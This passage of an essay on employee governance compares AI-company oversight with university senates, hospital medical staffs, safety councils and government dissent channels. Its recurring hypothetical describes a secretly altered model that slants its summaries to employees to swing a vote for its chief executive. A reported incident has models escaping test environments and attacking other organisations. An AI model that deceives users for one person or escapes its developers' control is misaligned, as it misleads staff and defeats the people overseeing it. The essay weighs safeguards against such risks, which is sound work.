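Altman's supporters can argue that the staff corrected a mistake. The directors had removed the head of a successful company without warning and had given employees no example of the dishonesty they alleged. According to the letter, they had also told the company's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Employees who knew Altman and depended on the company had reason to think the board was reckless. A law firm's later review found that the board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, and that his conduct had not made removal necessary. The review carries less weight because the board that commissioned it was formed as a result of the revolt, and because OpenAI published only a summary.

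On the other reading, the staff disabled the only body that could remove the chief executive. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board, had not told it in advance about the release of ChatGPT, and had given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. A board can hardly oversee a company if it cannot trust what the chief executive tells it. If Toner's account is right, the directors dismissed Altman for conduct that a board exists to address, and the employees reversed the decision without seeing the evidence.

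Both readings could be true. The directors may have been right about Altman and still have explained themselves so badly that the staff reasonably feared for the company. We can learn little from the episode about how employees would have judged the evidence, because they never had it. But they were able to overturn the board's decision anyway, and any later board must take that into account. The LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* similarly warns, in Anthropic's case, that real power inside an AI company may not match the formal arrangements.

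The size of the majority is also weaker evidence of support for Altman than it looks, because staff signed an open letter rather than voting in secret. Once 700 of 770 people had signed, colleagues could easily work out who had not, and Altman might soon be their boss again. Some signatories may have wanted him back, but others may have wanted to save their jobs or their share sale, or to avoid standing out. Altman might still have won a secret ballot, but probably by a smaller margin.

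### What OpenAI's staff can vote on now

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave its employees no say over the board. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation chooses all the directors, though it holds only 26% of the equity. Microsoft received about 27%, and the remaining 47% went to other investors and to current and former employees. Employees cannot use their shares to elect a director or dismiss the chief executive, whatever else those shares let them vote on.

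Like the board of 2023, the foundation has a clear right to replace the company's leaders and faces a workforce that might object. It isn't fully independent of the commercial company, because many of its directors also sit on that company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that people in that position would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two foundation directors have no vote on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

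Shares have also given OpenAI power over its staff. In May 2024, Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. A vote would have been of little use to an employee who expected to lose most of their savings by speaking out. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report, and Altman apologised.

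### Giving employees the last word

At OpenAI, nearly all employees took the chief executive's side against the board, although people who want a staff vote as a check on AI companies often imagine employees restraining a reckless chief executive. The employees' support is not surprising, because a chief executive speaks to the staff every week, approves their pay and may have made many of them rich, while most employees have never met the outside directors. Volkswagen's employee representatives also backed their chief executive, Martin Winterkorn.

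Giving staff the final decision on a dismissal could therefore make a popular chief executive harder to remove than in an ordinary company. The risk is greatest when the directors are acting on confidential evidence. They may be unable to show it to 3,000 employees because it concerns a security weakness or would identify the person who reported it, while the chief executive can deny everything at a company meeting.

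A few rules would reduce this risk. Before the vote, an independent lawyer could examine the evidence and publish a summary that both sides had a chance to correct. The chief executive could go on leave until the vote and give up control of internal announcements. The ballot could be secret, and the company could postpone any sale of staff shares or guarantee that it would go ahead at the same price whatever the result. Either step on the share sale would remove a motive that OpenAI's employees had, though the value of their remaining shares would still depend on the company's success.

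It might be better to let staff start an investigation than to give them the final decision. If 10% of employees could require the trust or the board to investigate a specific concern, they would have a power that Anthropic's reported rule does not give them, and they could not use it to reverse a chief executive's dismissal. Staff could misuse this power by demanding inquiries into every unpopular decision, but an unnecessary inquiry does much less damage than wrongly reversing a dismissal.

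### A secret model at Anthropic or OpenAI

At Anthropic, each of the five engineers asked to build the private model would have a staff vote, but it would not help them at first. Holding Class E shares would not entitle anyone to learn about the project or to stop it. Under the rule as reported, the engineers could not call a vote, so they would have to use the company's internal reporting channel or approach someone with more power.

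The trustees would be one choice, since they could replace directors who refused to act on good evidence, and the other founders would be another. A chief executive who belongs to the founders' company has only one of its seven votes, and any four of the other six could elect three directors willing to support a dismissal. Then only one of the trust's directors would need to vote for it, and the designated director could no longer prevent it.

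If most founders stayed loyal to the chief executive, the dispute could reach the staff through the designated seat. By then the altered model, secretly instructed to favour the chief executive, would be in use across the company. Many of the 3,000 voters would probably ask it to summarise the two sides' statements or explain an unfamiliar rule. It would not have to lie to each of them, because in a vote of 1,510 to 1,490, summaries slightly kinder to the chief executive would reverse the result if they changed 11 minds. The trust would have to insist that staff receive the evidence directly from a person, and that the company switch off the suspect model or replace it with an older version until the vote was over.

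OpenAI's foundation could dismiss the chief executive without asking the staff, but it would have to expect another revolt. The directors would have an advantage that the 2023 board lacked, because the employees would be among those deceived. An outside expert could show the employees what the model had been trained to hide. If the directors announced only that the chief executive had not been candid, as the board did in 2023, they might well lose again.

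## University faculties and hospital medical staffs

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have had some influence over who runs the company, but they have no authority over particular decisions. American universities and hospitals divide authority by subject. Professors largely decide what to teach and who is qualified to teach it. Doctors assess which of their colleagues are fit to operate. Executives control the budget, the buildings and most other matters. The idea behind both arrangements is that a president or a hospital manager can't judge a chemistry syllabus or a surgeon's technique, so those decisions should be made by people who can.

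Like professors and doctors, AI researchers could claim authority based on their expertise. They are better placed than a chief executive to judge whether a model's training data contains hidden instructions. They would have more trouble claiming authority over whose interests a model should serve, because the chief executive could call that a matter of company policy.

### What professors decide

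The usual reference point for universities is the *Statement on Government of Colleges and Universities*, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) drew up in 1966 with one organisation representing colleges and another representing their governing boards. Under the statement, the faculty has primary responsibility for the curriculum, teaching methods, research, and the hiring, promotion and dismissal of professors. The board has the final word, but should overrule the faculty on these subjects only in exceptional circumstances, and should then give its reasons and let the faculty respond. The board and faculty should search for a new president together, and the president should make sure the board hears the faculty's views, including dissenting ones.

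None of this is law. The AAUP adopted the statement, while the other two organisations only commended it to their members. A faculty's powers depend on its university's rules, which the board can usually change.

Most universities have a faculty senate, an elected body that represents the whole faculty. The University of Kentucky's senate was one of the stronger ones until 2024. Its 94 faculty members and about 16 students could reject new courses and degree programmes (Quinn 2024, *Faculty Power on the Line in Kentucky*). Many senators also have tenure, so they can vote against the president without risking their jobs. A university can dismiss a tenured professor only for a serious reason, such as misconduct or a financial emergency, and normally only after a hearing that involves other professors.

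### Votes of no confidence

Professors can't dismiss a university president, but their senate can hold a vote of no confidence. Zahneis (2022) reported such votes at at least 24 institutions in 2021, the most in recent history but a small share of the thousands of colleges in the United States.

About half of university leaders who face a no-confidence vote leave soon afterwards. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that about 51% left within a year. LetsGoDU (2025), a blog about the University of Denver, says that figure is based on 235 votes between 1989 and 2022. It also cites a separate study in which 32 of 57 campus leaders left within six months. *No-confidence votes in higher education are not just theatre* (Nietzel and Ambrose, 2026), by two former university presidents, gives a similar estimate based on about 75 votes over five decades.

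It is hard to tell how many of these leaders the votes drove out, because professors vote against presidents who are already in trouble. If presidents normally last seven years, about 14% would leave in any given year without a vote, but the gap between that and 51% may partly reflect the trouble that led to the votes. *Exploring Involuntary Presidential Turnover in American Higher Education*, which covers 1,029 presidential terms between 1988 and 2016, identifies seven causes of forced departures, including loss of faculty confidence, loss of the board's confidence and financial controversy. A president may face all three at once. A fair comparison would need presidents in equally serious trouble whose faculties did not vote.

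The decision that caused a no-confidence vote may stand even if the leader leaves. Professors at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln voted no confidence in their chancellor, Rodney Bennett, in 2025 after failing to stop programme cuts. Bennett resigned less than two months later, shortly after the board approved the cuts, according to Higher Ed Dive.

The procedure is often improvised. *Power of the Faculty* (Nadler, Lu and Miller, 2017) surveyed senate leaders and found that few knew whether their campus had formal guidelines for such votes. An AI company could do better by writing down in advance who may call a vote and when the board must respond.

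### The trap in the Yeshiva case

Professors at Yeshiva University, a private university in New York, tried to unionise in 1974. They won an election, but the university refused to bargain. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the university by five votes to four because its professors had so much power that they counted as managers. At each of the university's schools, the faculty effectively decided the courses, the grading system and the admission standards. One dean estimated that the university followed 98% of the faculty's hiring recommendations. When the director of a teacher-training school suggested moving it to Brooklyn to attract students, the professors refused, and it stayed in Manhattan.

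The NLRB, the federal labour agency, had argued that professors were not managers because they followed their own professional judgement rather than management's instructions. The Court replied that a university's main policy is to provide a good education, so the professors' professional interests were the same as the university's. It added that an employer is entitled to the undivided loyalty of the people who make its policy.

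Much of that reasoning would apply to an AI company whose researchers decided which models were safe to release. The company could not easily avoid the problem by calling their decisions recommendations, because the Court looked at whether management usually followed the faculty's advice, and it gave no weight to a veto that Yeshiva's administrators rarely used. It also made no difference that the faculty acted as a group. The Court noted that the NLRB had previously treated employees as managers when they jointly owned enough shares to have a substantial voice in the business.

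Researchers on a safety committee therefore probably keep their union rights if management ignores the committee's advice, but may lose them if management follows it. If they lose those rights, the company could refuse to bargain with them and could generally dismiss them for organising.

The Court said in the ruling that professionals who only do routine work on projects assigned to them, such as engineers who lead project teams, remain protected. In 2014 the NLRB adopted a test that made it harder for universities to rely on powers that professors have only on paper (see the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Faculty Can Unionize Absent Actual Managerial Control, NLRB Decides*, 2014). A federal appeals court accepted most of that test in 2019.

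An AI company could put fewer people's labour-law rights at risk by giving authority to a small elected committee rather than to an assembly of all researchers, which might endanger everyone's. Giving up those rights in exchange for authority could still be worthwhile, because American labour law gives little protection to people who protest about what a product does. The company could also write protection against unfair dismissal into committee members' contracts, and this would apply even if the law regards them as managers.

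### Kentucky and Texas take the power back

The University of Kentucky's trustees abolished the University Senate in less than four months. In late February 2024 they asked the president, Eli Capilouto, for new rules that recognised the board's "primacy" in making policy, and in April they gave preliminary approval. On 6 May the senate voted no confidence in Capilouto by 58 to 24, with 11 abstentions, and the board's chair declared unequivocal support for him the same day (Hoptown Chronicle's *University of Kentucky Senate votes no confidence in president over governance changes*). On 14 June the trustees voted 19 to 1 to replace the senate with an advisory one, and Capilouto was still president a year later.

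Capilouto argued that the old system was slow and ignored students and staff. The dean of medicine told Quinn that the senate had taken more than a year to approve a new biochemistry requirement for applicants. The student government and the body representing other staff supported the change. But the trustees had commissioned a consultants' report that they did not share with the senate, and the one trustee who voted no complained that board members had not seen it either (Hoptown Chronicle, *University of Kentucky trustees give final OK to new decision-making rules*, 2024). In a letter to Capilouto, the AAUP (2024) objected that the 1966 principles call for faculty and board to design such bodies jointly.

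Two professors held elected faculty seats on Kentucky's board. One cast the only vote against abolition, and the other voted for it, saying that a clear majority of the faculty agreed. A staff representative on an AI company's board could similarly side with management, either from conviction or because the staff are divided.

In June 2026 the trustees took further control by giving themselves the power to approve the appointment of deans (Hufana, *UK votes to move dean appointment authority to Board of Trustees*). A policy required by the state also lets the university remove professors for financial reasons, according to Burris's *New policy makes it easier for UK to dismiss faculty* (2026).

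In Texas, the state legislature weakened the senates at every public university. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 37* (2025) took effect that September, with these rules:

- Only the governing board can create a faculty senate, and the senate can only advise.
- The university's president appoints the senate's presiding officer, that officer's deputy and its secretary. Unless the board decides otherwise, the president also picks one member from each college.
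- Elected members serve two years and must then sit out for two. Members whom the president appointed can serve six one-year terms in a row.
- The president can remove a member for misconduct, missing meetings or failing to stay within the senate's role, if the provost, the chief academic officer, recommends it.
- The senate must record who attends any meeting that deals with a vote of no confidence.

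The law also forbids anyone to use shared governance to "obstruct, delay, or undermine necessary institutional reforms". Executives can describe almost any plan as necessary, so a body bound by this rule can't do much to check them.

The Texas State University System let its senates lapse that September and planned to approve new ones later, while the University of Texas regents allowed campus presidents to set up less independent replacements (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Supporters of the law saw it as restoring democratic control. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, had complained that professors pushed "woke agendas" and had too much influence over hiring. Democrats won the governorship and the state House in November 2026, which could change who sits on the boards of regents (Quinn and Whitford, 2026, *Democrats’ Texas Takeover Could Reshape Boards and More*). Republicans kept the state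 Senate, so a repeal would need some of their votes.

An AI company's board could take back a power it had given researchers even faster than Kentucky's board did, because it doesn't have to meet in public. Researchers would be safer if the company's charter gave them the power and required their consent to change that provision.

### How doctors govern themselves

Doctors' self-government has firmer legal support. Nearly every American hospital depends on payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. To receive them, a hospital must have an organised medical staff, made up mainly of doctors allowed to practise there. The medical staff adopts its own bylaws, which the hospital's governing body must approve, and answers to that body for the quality of care. The governing body must also consult the leader of the medical staff directly, so doctors' concerns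 can reach it without going through the chief executive.

The medical staff's main power is over credentials, the process of deciding who may practise and what they may do:

1. A doctor applies to the hospital, and the medical staff examines the applicant's licence, training and record.
2. The medical staff recommends which "privileges" the doctor should have. A surgeon might get permission to remove an appendix but not to operate on the heart.
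3. The governing body makes the decision after considering the recommendation.
4. Colleagues keep reviewing the doctor's work, a process called peer review. If they find problems, they can recommend restricting or ending the privileges, and the doctor can usually demand a hearing.

When a doctor appears to be an immediate danger to patients, the hospital can suspend the doctor's privileges before holding a hearing. It must report most restrictions that last more than 30 days to a national database, which other hospitals check before they grant a doctor privileges.

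### Avera Marshall and Tulare

In 2012 the board of Avera Marshall, a hospital in south-western Minnesota, replaced the medical staff's bylaws without the staff's agreement. The old bylaws gave the doctors a vote on amendments. The medical staff and two of its leaders sued, arguing that the rewrite shifted power from doctors to administrators. Two lower courts held that the medical staff could not sue as a body and that its bylaws were not a contract.

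In a divided decision in December 2014, the Minnesota Supreme Court reversed both rulings. It held that the medical staff could sue in its own name. It also held that the bylaws were a contract between the hospital and each doctor, because doctors agreed to follow them in return for their privileges. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the rewrite had broken that contract. Courts in some other states have refused to treat medical staff bylaws as contracts.

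The ruling would be useful to AI researchers too. A company that sets up a staff safety committee could state in the committee's rules, and in each employment contract, that the rules bind the company, that it can't amend them without the committee's consent, and that the committee may sue. Avera Marshall's doctors spent more than two years in court establishing those points.

In January 2016 the elected board of Tulare Regional Medical Center, a public hospital in California's Central Valley, dissolved the medical staff organisation. It removed the officers whom the doctors had elected, installed others and adopted new bylaws without a vote of the doctors. The hospital said that the old leadership had failed to correct problems that inspectors had found. The ousted medical staff sued with the support of the California Medical Association.

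California law supported the doctors. Since 2005 it has expressly given medical staffs the right to choose and remove their own officers, hire their own lawyers and propose bylaws that the board may not unreasonably reject. But the case moved slowly, and before it was resolved the hospital filed for bankruptcy in September 2017 and closed the following month. By then local voters had changed the board, which later settled with the doctors and restored the original medical staff. In 2020 county prosecutors brought financial crime charges against the head of the company that had managed the hospital.

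The charges concerned the hospital's money, not its doctors, and they don't prove that the old medical staff would have discovered anything. But the case does show that a good legal right can take too long to enforce. Throughout the dispute, the doctors had a right to independence that they could not use. A court order preserving the old arrangement until the judge ruled would have helped them more than the eventual settlement did.

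### What AI researchers lack

A surgeon's right to practise comes from a state licensing board, not the hospital, so a surgeon who clashes with one hospital may still be able to work at another. The licence also gives the surgeon a reason to refuse a bad order, since obeying it could end their career. AI researchers have no such licence. American states introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013, but only 81 people took it before the organisers withdrew it in 2019.

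Medicine also has codes of conduct that licensing boards and courts take seriously. Computing has codes too, including one from the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's largest professional society. The association can expel members who break its code, but they can still work as engineers.

The most important support for staff voice is probably an outside body that can punish the institution. The Joint Commission, a private organisation that inspects and accredits most American hospitals, does not let either the board or the medical staff change the bylaws alone. A hospital that loses its accreditation risks its Medicare payments. Universities likewise need accreditation for their students to receive federal aid, and accreditors commonly ask about the faculty's role in academic decisions. This did not protect the senates in Kentucky or Texas, because an advisory senate still gives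 the faculty a role.

Universities have one internal body that their presidents can't overrule. Under federal rules, an institutional review board must approve most federally funded research on human subjects, and no university official can approve a study it has rejected. Its members are often professors at the same university, and individually they may have no more influence than a member of the faculty senate. They can stop a study because the government that funds it requires the board's approval.

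A company could copy tenure by promising certain researchers that it will not dismiss them without a hearing before an independent panel. It could not create a licence or an accreditor with power over its income, but a government could. For instance, a government could buy models only from companies whose technical staff must approve changes to their strongest models.

### When professionals protect themselves

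In the early 1980s Timothy Patrick was a surgeon in the small town of Astoria, Oregon. He had turned down a partnership at the local clinic and set up a competing practice. Doctors from the clinic dominated the medical staff of the town's only hospital, which moved to end his privileges, saying his care was substandard. Patrick resigned and sued. A jury found that the clinic's doctors had used peer review to get rid of a competitor and awarded him $650,000, which the court tripled under antitrust law. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld his right to sue.

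Peer review can also be too lenient. Public Citizen, a consumer group, found in 2009 that almost half of American hospitals had not reported any doctor to the national database since it opened in 1990. It is unlikely that so many hospitals had nobody to report in 17 years or more, though some are small and some may have dealt with problems informally. Doctors refer patients to one another and may not want to make enemies of their colleagues.

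At universities, tenure protects professors who criticise the president, but it also protects those who have stopped preparing lectures. Many votes of no confidence follow cuts that threaten professors' jobs. Nietzel and Ambrose warn that such votes can harden factions and prevent compromise when a university needs to balance its budget. They still want more faculty influence, including voting seats on governing boards. Nietzel told Higher Ed Dive that a professor whom administrators feared for constantly second-guessing them turned out to be an outstanding board member.

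AI researchers with authority over each other's work could behave like the doctors in Astoria. A senior group might find safety problems mainly in a rival group's projects, or overlook them in the project that will raise everyone's share price. Outside members on the reviewing committee and a right of appeal would help with both problems. The committee's authority should also be narrow, because researchers who can block any model they dislike would soon give the board a good argument for abolishing the committee, as the year-long wait for a biochemistry requirement did in Kentucky.

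### The five engineers under professional self-rule

Suppose first that the AI company has a staff of 3,000 and a faculty-style senate of 60 members, the limit that Texas set. There is about a 10% chance that one of the five engineers belongs to the senate. An engineer with something like tenure could refuse the chief executive's request and report it to the senate with little fear of dismissal. The senate could then vote no confidence, but half of the university leaders who lose such votes are still in office a year later. By then, the altered model would have had plenty of time to help build its successor.

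A system modelled on hospital credentials would work better. The company could require engineers to hold privileges to train its strongest models, as surgeons must to perform heart surgery. A committee of researchers would grant the privileges, review a sample of every team's training runs, and suspend anyone whose run appeared dangerous, pending a hearing. The review would not depend on a tip from one of the five, and a suspension could take effect within minutes if the company's computers blocked training jobs from people without privileges.

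The chief executive could get around this. The five could describe the private model as a security project and keep its data out of the sample, so the committee would also need the power to inspect secret projects. The chief executive could also order the staff who run the computers to accept the job anyway. Those staff would need the same protection from dismissal as the committee, and a copy of the refusal should go automatically to the board.

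Neither professors nor doctors can remove the chief executive themselves. The leader of the researchers' committee could take the evidence directly to the board, as the head of a medical staff can, and an honest, independent board would then have the evidence it needed to act. But if most board members were loyal to the chief executive, they could quickly dissolve the committee. The researchers might eventually win in court, but Tulare's doctors got their organisation back only after their hospital went bankrupt.

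## Safety councils, ombudspersons and dissent channels

At the big AI companies, management or the board chooses the members of internal safety bodies. Staff do not elect them, unlike hospital doctors, who elect the officers of their medical staff. Ordinary employees take part mainly by reporting concerns, and since January 2026 a California law has required the largest developers to give some of them an anonymous way to do so.

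### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic depends heavily on one person, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, the officer approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts and interprets the policy. Every three to six months the company publishes a report on the risks of its models. The chief executive and the officer jointly approve the report and decide whether development can continue, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk rivals already create. The policy's governance rules don't cover a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. The first two people to hold the job, Sam McCandlish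 and Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations to the chief executive, while the non-profit foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the committee governs safety and security practices across the organisation, including the commercial company.

Google DeepMind has described two councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the company's chief operating officer and its head of responsibility, reviewed projects against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, dealt with extreme risks from very capable systems. DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework gave the councils a role in reviewing the company's plans for models that reach dangerous levels of capability. These descriptions predate the 2026 reorganisation that moved the responsibility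 team to another department.

| Body | Who chooses its members | Elected staff | What it can do | Can the chief executive overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified in the governance rules | No | Approves decisions jointly with the chief executive | Unclear |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The company's leaders | No | Recommends | Yes |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | No | Can halt a release | No |
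| Google DeepMind's councils | Management | No | Review projects and safety plans | Google has not published a rule |

OpenAI's committee is the only one of these bodies that clearly has power over the chief executive, and it mostly uses that power when a model is about to be released. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, covers released models but includes internally used models only "in some cases", which concern the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A chief executive who had a model deliberately altered could argue that it was doing what its overseers wanted.

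### Anthropic's reporting channel

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the scaling policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, with options that include the officer and at least one executive who does not work for the officer. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the person who reported, and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If a report proves correct and involves a serious safety risk, the company must tell the board immediately. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Google DeepMind's staff were still seeking that promise from their employer in late 2026.

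In February 2026 the company added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The informal option is useful because an engineer who has seen one odd instruction may not be sure that it breaks any rule.

The channel has two gaps. First, it covers only breaches of one policy. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, points out that it isn't a complete whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate rules. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* also list an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety suggestions, but neither is designed for accusing an executive. Second, the governance rules require a board member to be among the recipients of a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer, but they don't require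 this for complaints about the chief executive.

Anthropic gives its staff an unusual amount of information. At least 200 employees receive each risk report without redactions, and everyone with regular security clearance receives a version with very few redactions. An employee who knows about an unreported project could notice that it is missing from the report. The company also expects some of these readers to complain if the public version leaves out too much. Proposals for a right to know separately address what staff should be entitled to be told.

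### The warnings that OpenAI's executives ignored

In 2026 two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reported that some staff had raised concerns about the company's security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

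Nobody had hidden anything from these employees, and they could easily reach the people in charge, but they had no one with the authority to delay the tests while someone else examined the complaint. A better hotline would have made little difference, because the executives had already read the warning. Automatically copying the warning to the board's safety committee might have helped, since the committee could have asked the executives to justify their answer.

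In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an anonymous process for raising concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

### California's SB 53

California turned part of that request into law. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law touches internal bodies in several ways:

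- The company must provide a reasonable process for anonymous reports. It must update the person who reported every month on the investigation and on what it has done in response.
- The company's officers and directors must see the reports and the responses at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, that person is left out.
- The company must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The default is every three months, but the company can propose another reasonable schedule.
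- The company may not retaliate against a protected employee who reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The rule on accused officers addresses the gap in Anthropic's policy in principle. But someone still has to keep the report from the chief executive for up to three months before the directors see it, and that person may well work for the chief executive.

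The law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a safety team clearly qualifies, but an engineer who prepares training data might not. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, although it doesn't entitle them to an anonymous channel or monthly updates.

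The report also has to concern a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", which is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An engineer could argue that a model that deceives the company for its chief executive is evading its developer's control, because the developer is the company. The chief executive would answer that the model is under firm control. The engineer would have a stronger case if the company had told the public or the state something false about its models, because SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic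 risk.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that companies should have: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team that checks whether those controls work, an outside auditor who checks again, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems get fixed.

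The companies later agreed on dates. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by that January date. No date is set for the auditors to finish their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

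The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that President Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". None of the four layers gives ordinary staff a seat or a way to complain. The fourth could still help them a good deal, because it lets a technical team reach independent directors without going through the chief executive. Its value depends on details that the companies can decide for themselves. If the chief executive can dismiss the head of the internal team, or choose which models the auditor sees, the committee will hear only about problems that the chief executive is willing to disclose.

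### What an ombudsperson can and cannot do

Someone who has seen something worrying often wants to talk it over before making a formal report. Many universities, companies and public agencies employ an ombudsperson for this. The word comes from Sweden, whose parliament has appointed an ombudsman since 1809 to investigate officials and, if necessary, prosecute them. The version found inside organisations has none of those powers. The International Ombuds Association, the main professional body, sets four standards for it:

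- Independence: the ombudsperson stands outside the normal chain of command, usually reports to the very top of the organisation, and holds no other job there that could create a conflict.
- Neutrality: they take neither the employee's side nor management's, and push only for a fair process.
- Confidentiality: they do not reveal who came to them or what was said without permission, except where someone faces an imminent risk of serious harm.
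- Informality: they listen, explain the options, carry messages and mediate. They do not conduct formal investigations or decide who is right.

The ombudsperson cannot compel anything because that power would destroy the other features of the role. If the ombudsperson could order a team to stop training a model, the team would want to know the accusation and the evidence, and would be entitled to reply. The ombudsperson would have to keep records, hear both sides and make a finding, as a judge does, and could no longer promise the employee who raised the concern that the conversation would stay private. People who weren't ready to accuse anyone would stop coming.

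Telling an ombudsperson normally does not count as telling the company. This protects the employee's privacy, but the company then has no duty to act, and the employee may not yet have the legal protection that comes with a formal report. Confidentiality also has limits in court. In *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas* (1997), a US federal appeals court refused to let an aircraft company withhold an ombudsman's documents from a former employee who was suing it.

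An ombudsperson can report patterns without naming the people who raised them. If four engineers from different teams separately report being told to skip a review, the ombudsperson can tell the board that staff are under pressure to skip reviews. This works less well when only five people know about a project, because almost any detail would reveal who had talked.

### Differing opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

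The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, gives its employees a formal procedure for challenging a technical decision. It calls such a challenge a differing professional opinion. Under the version that the agency adopted in 2015, it works as follows:

1. The employee first discusses the disagreement with a supervisor. If that fails, the employee files a written statement that describes the agency's position, their own view and what could happen if the agency ignores it.
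2. A programme manager checks that the matter qualifies. Personal grievances do not.
3. A senior manager, usually the head of the office concerned, appoints a panel of about three people who did not work on the original decision. The employee proposes candidates for one of the places.
4. The panel agrees with the employee on a summary of the issues, studies them and reports to the senior manager.
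5. The senior manager decides and gives reasons. The agency's goal is to do this within 120 days of accepting the case.
6. The employee then has a few weeks to appeal, normally to the Executive Director for Operations, the agency's most senior staff official, whose decision is final.
7. The employee can ask the agency to publish the case file once it has removed sensitive material.

A companion procedure, called non-concurrence, applies before the agency has decided. An employee asked to sign off on a document can refuse and attach their reasons. Those reasons stay with the document as it moves up to the approving manager, who can still sign it.

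Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used both channels. Geologists had found a new fault close to the plant. Peck argued that, under its licence, the plant should shut down until its owner had shown that the reactors could withstand the earthquakes the fault might cause. He filed a non-concurrence in 2012 and a differing professional opinion in July 2013. A panel reviewed his case, and the agency rejected it in May 2014, well after the 120 days. Peck appealed and lost that September, and the plant kept running throughout.

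Whether or not Peck was right about the fault, he got three things that OpenAI's two employees did not: people who had not made the original decision examined his argument, a named official had to answer it in writing, and the public could eventually read both sides. But managers made the decision at every stage, and nothing stopped while they considered his argument.

Employees file only a handful of these opinions a year, perhaps because most disagreements end in a conversation with a supervisor, or because people are afraid to file. Surveys by the agency's inspector general provide some evidence of fear, finding that many staff doubt that the procedures work or that using them is safe for their careers. In 2018 the agency published a study of reprisals in which employees who had filed dissents described poorer appraisals and lost assignments afterwards. These employees are civil servants,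 who have much stronger job security than most engineers at AI companies.

An AI company could easily copy the procedure, and could improve on it by having someone other than a manager make the decision. The head of the board's safety committee could appoint the panel and hear appeals. A wait of 120 days would be far too long if the company is already training the model, so a panel might have five working days to decide whether a concern is serious enough for a full review. Work would have to stop in the meantime only if someone had the power to order a binding halt, as Swedish safety representatives do.

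### The State Department's dissent channel

The US State Department has a simpler arrangement called the Dissent Channel, which it set up in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that staff could tell the Secretary of State that a policy was wrong. The department's policy planning office passes each message to the Secretary and other senior officials, and must send the dissenters a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. The department's rules forbid retaliation. The process doesn't include a panel, an appeal or a finding about who is right.

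The State Department promises dissenters only that someone senior will read their argument. This suits foreign policy disputes, which a panel can't settle the way engineers can determine whether a reactor meets its licence conditions. In 2016, for example, 51 diplomats urged the United States to bomb Syria, and no panel could have established whether it should.

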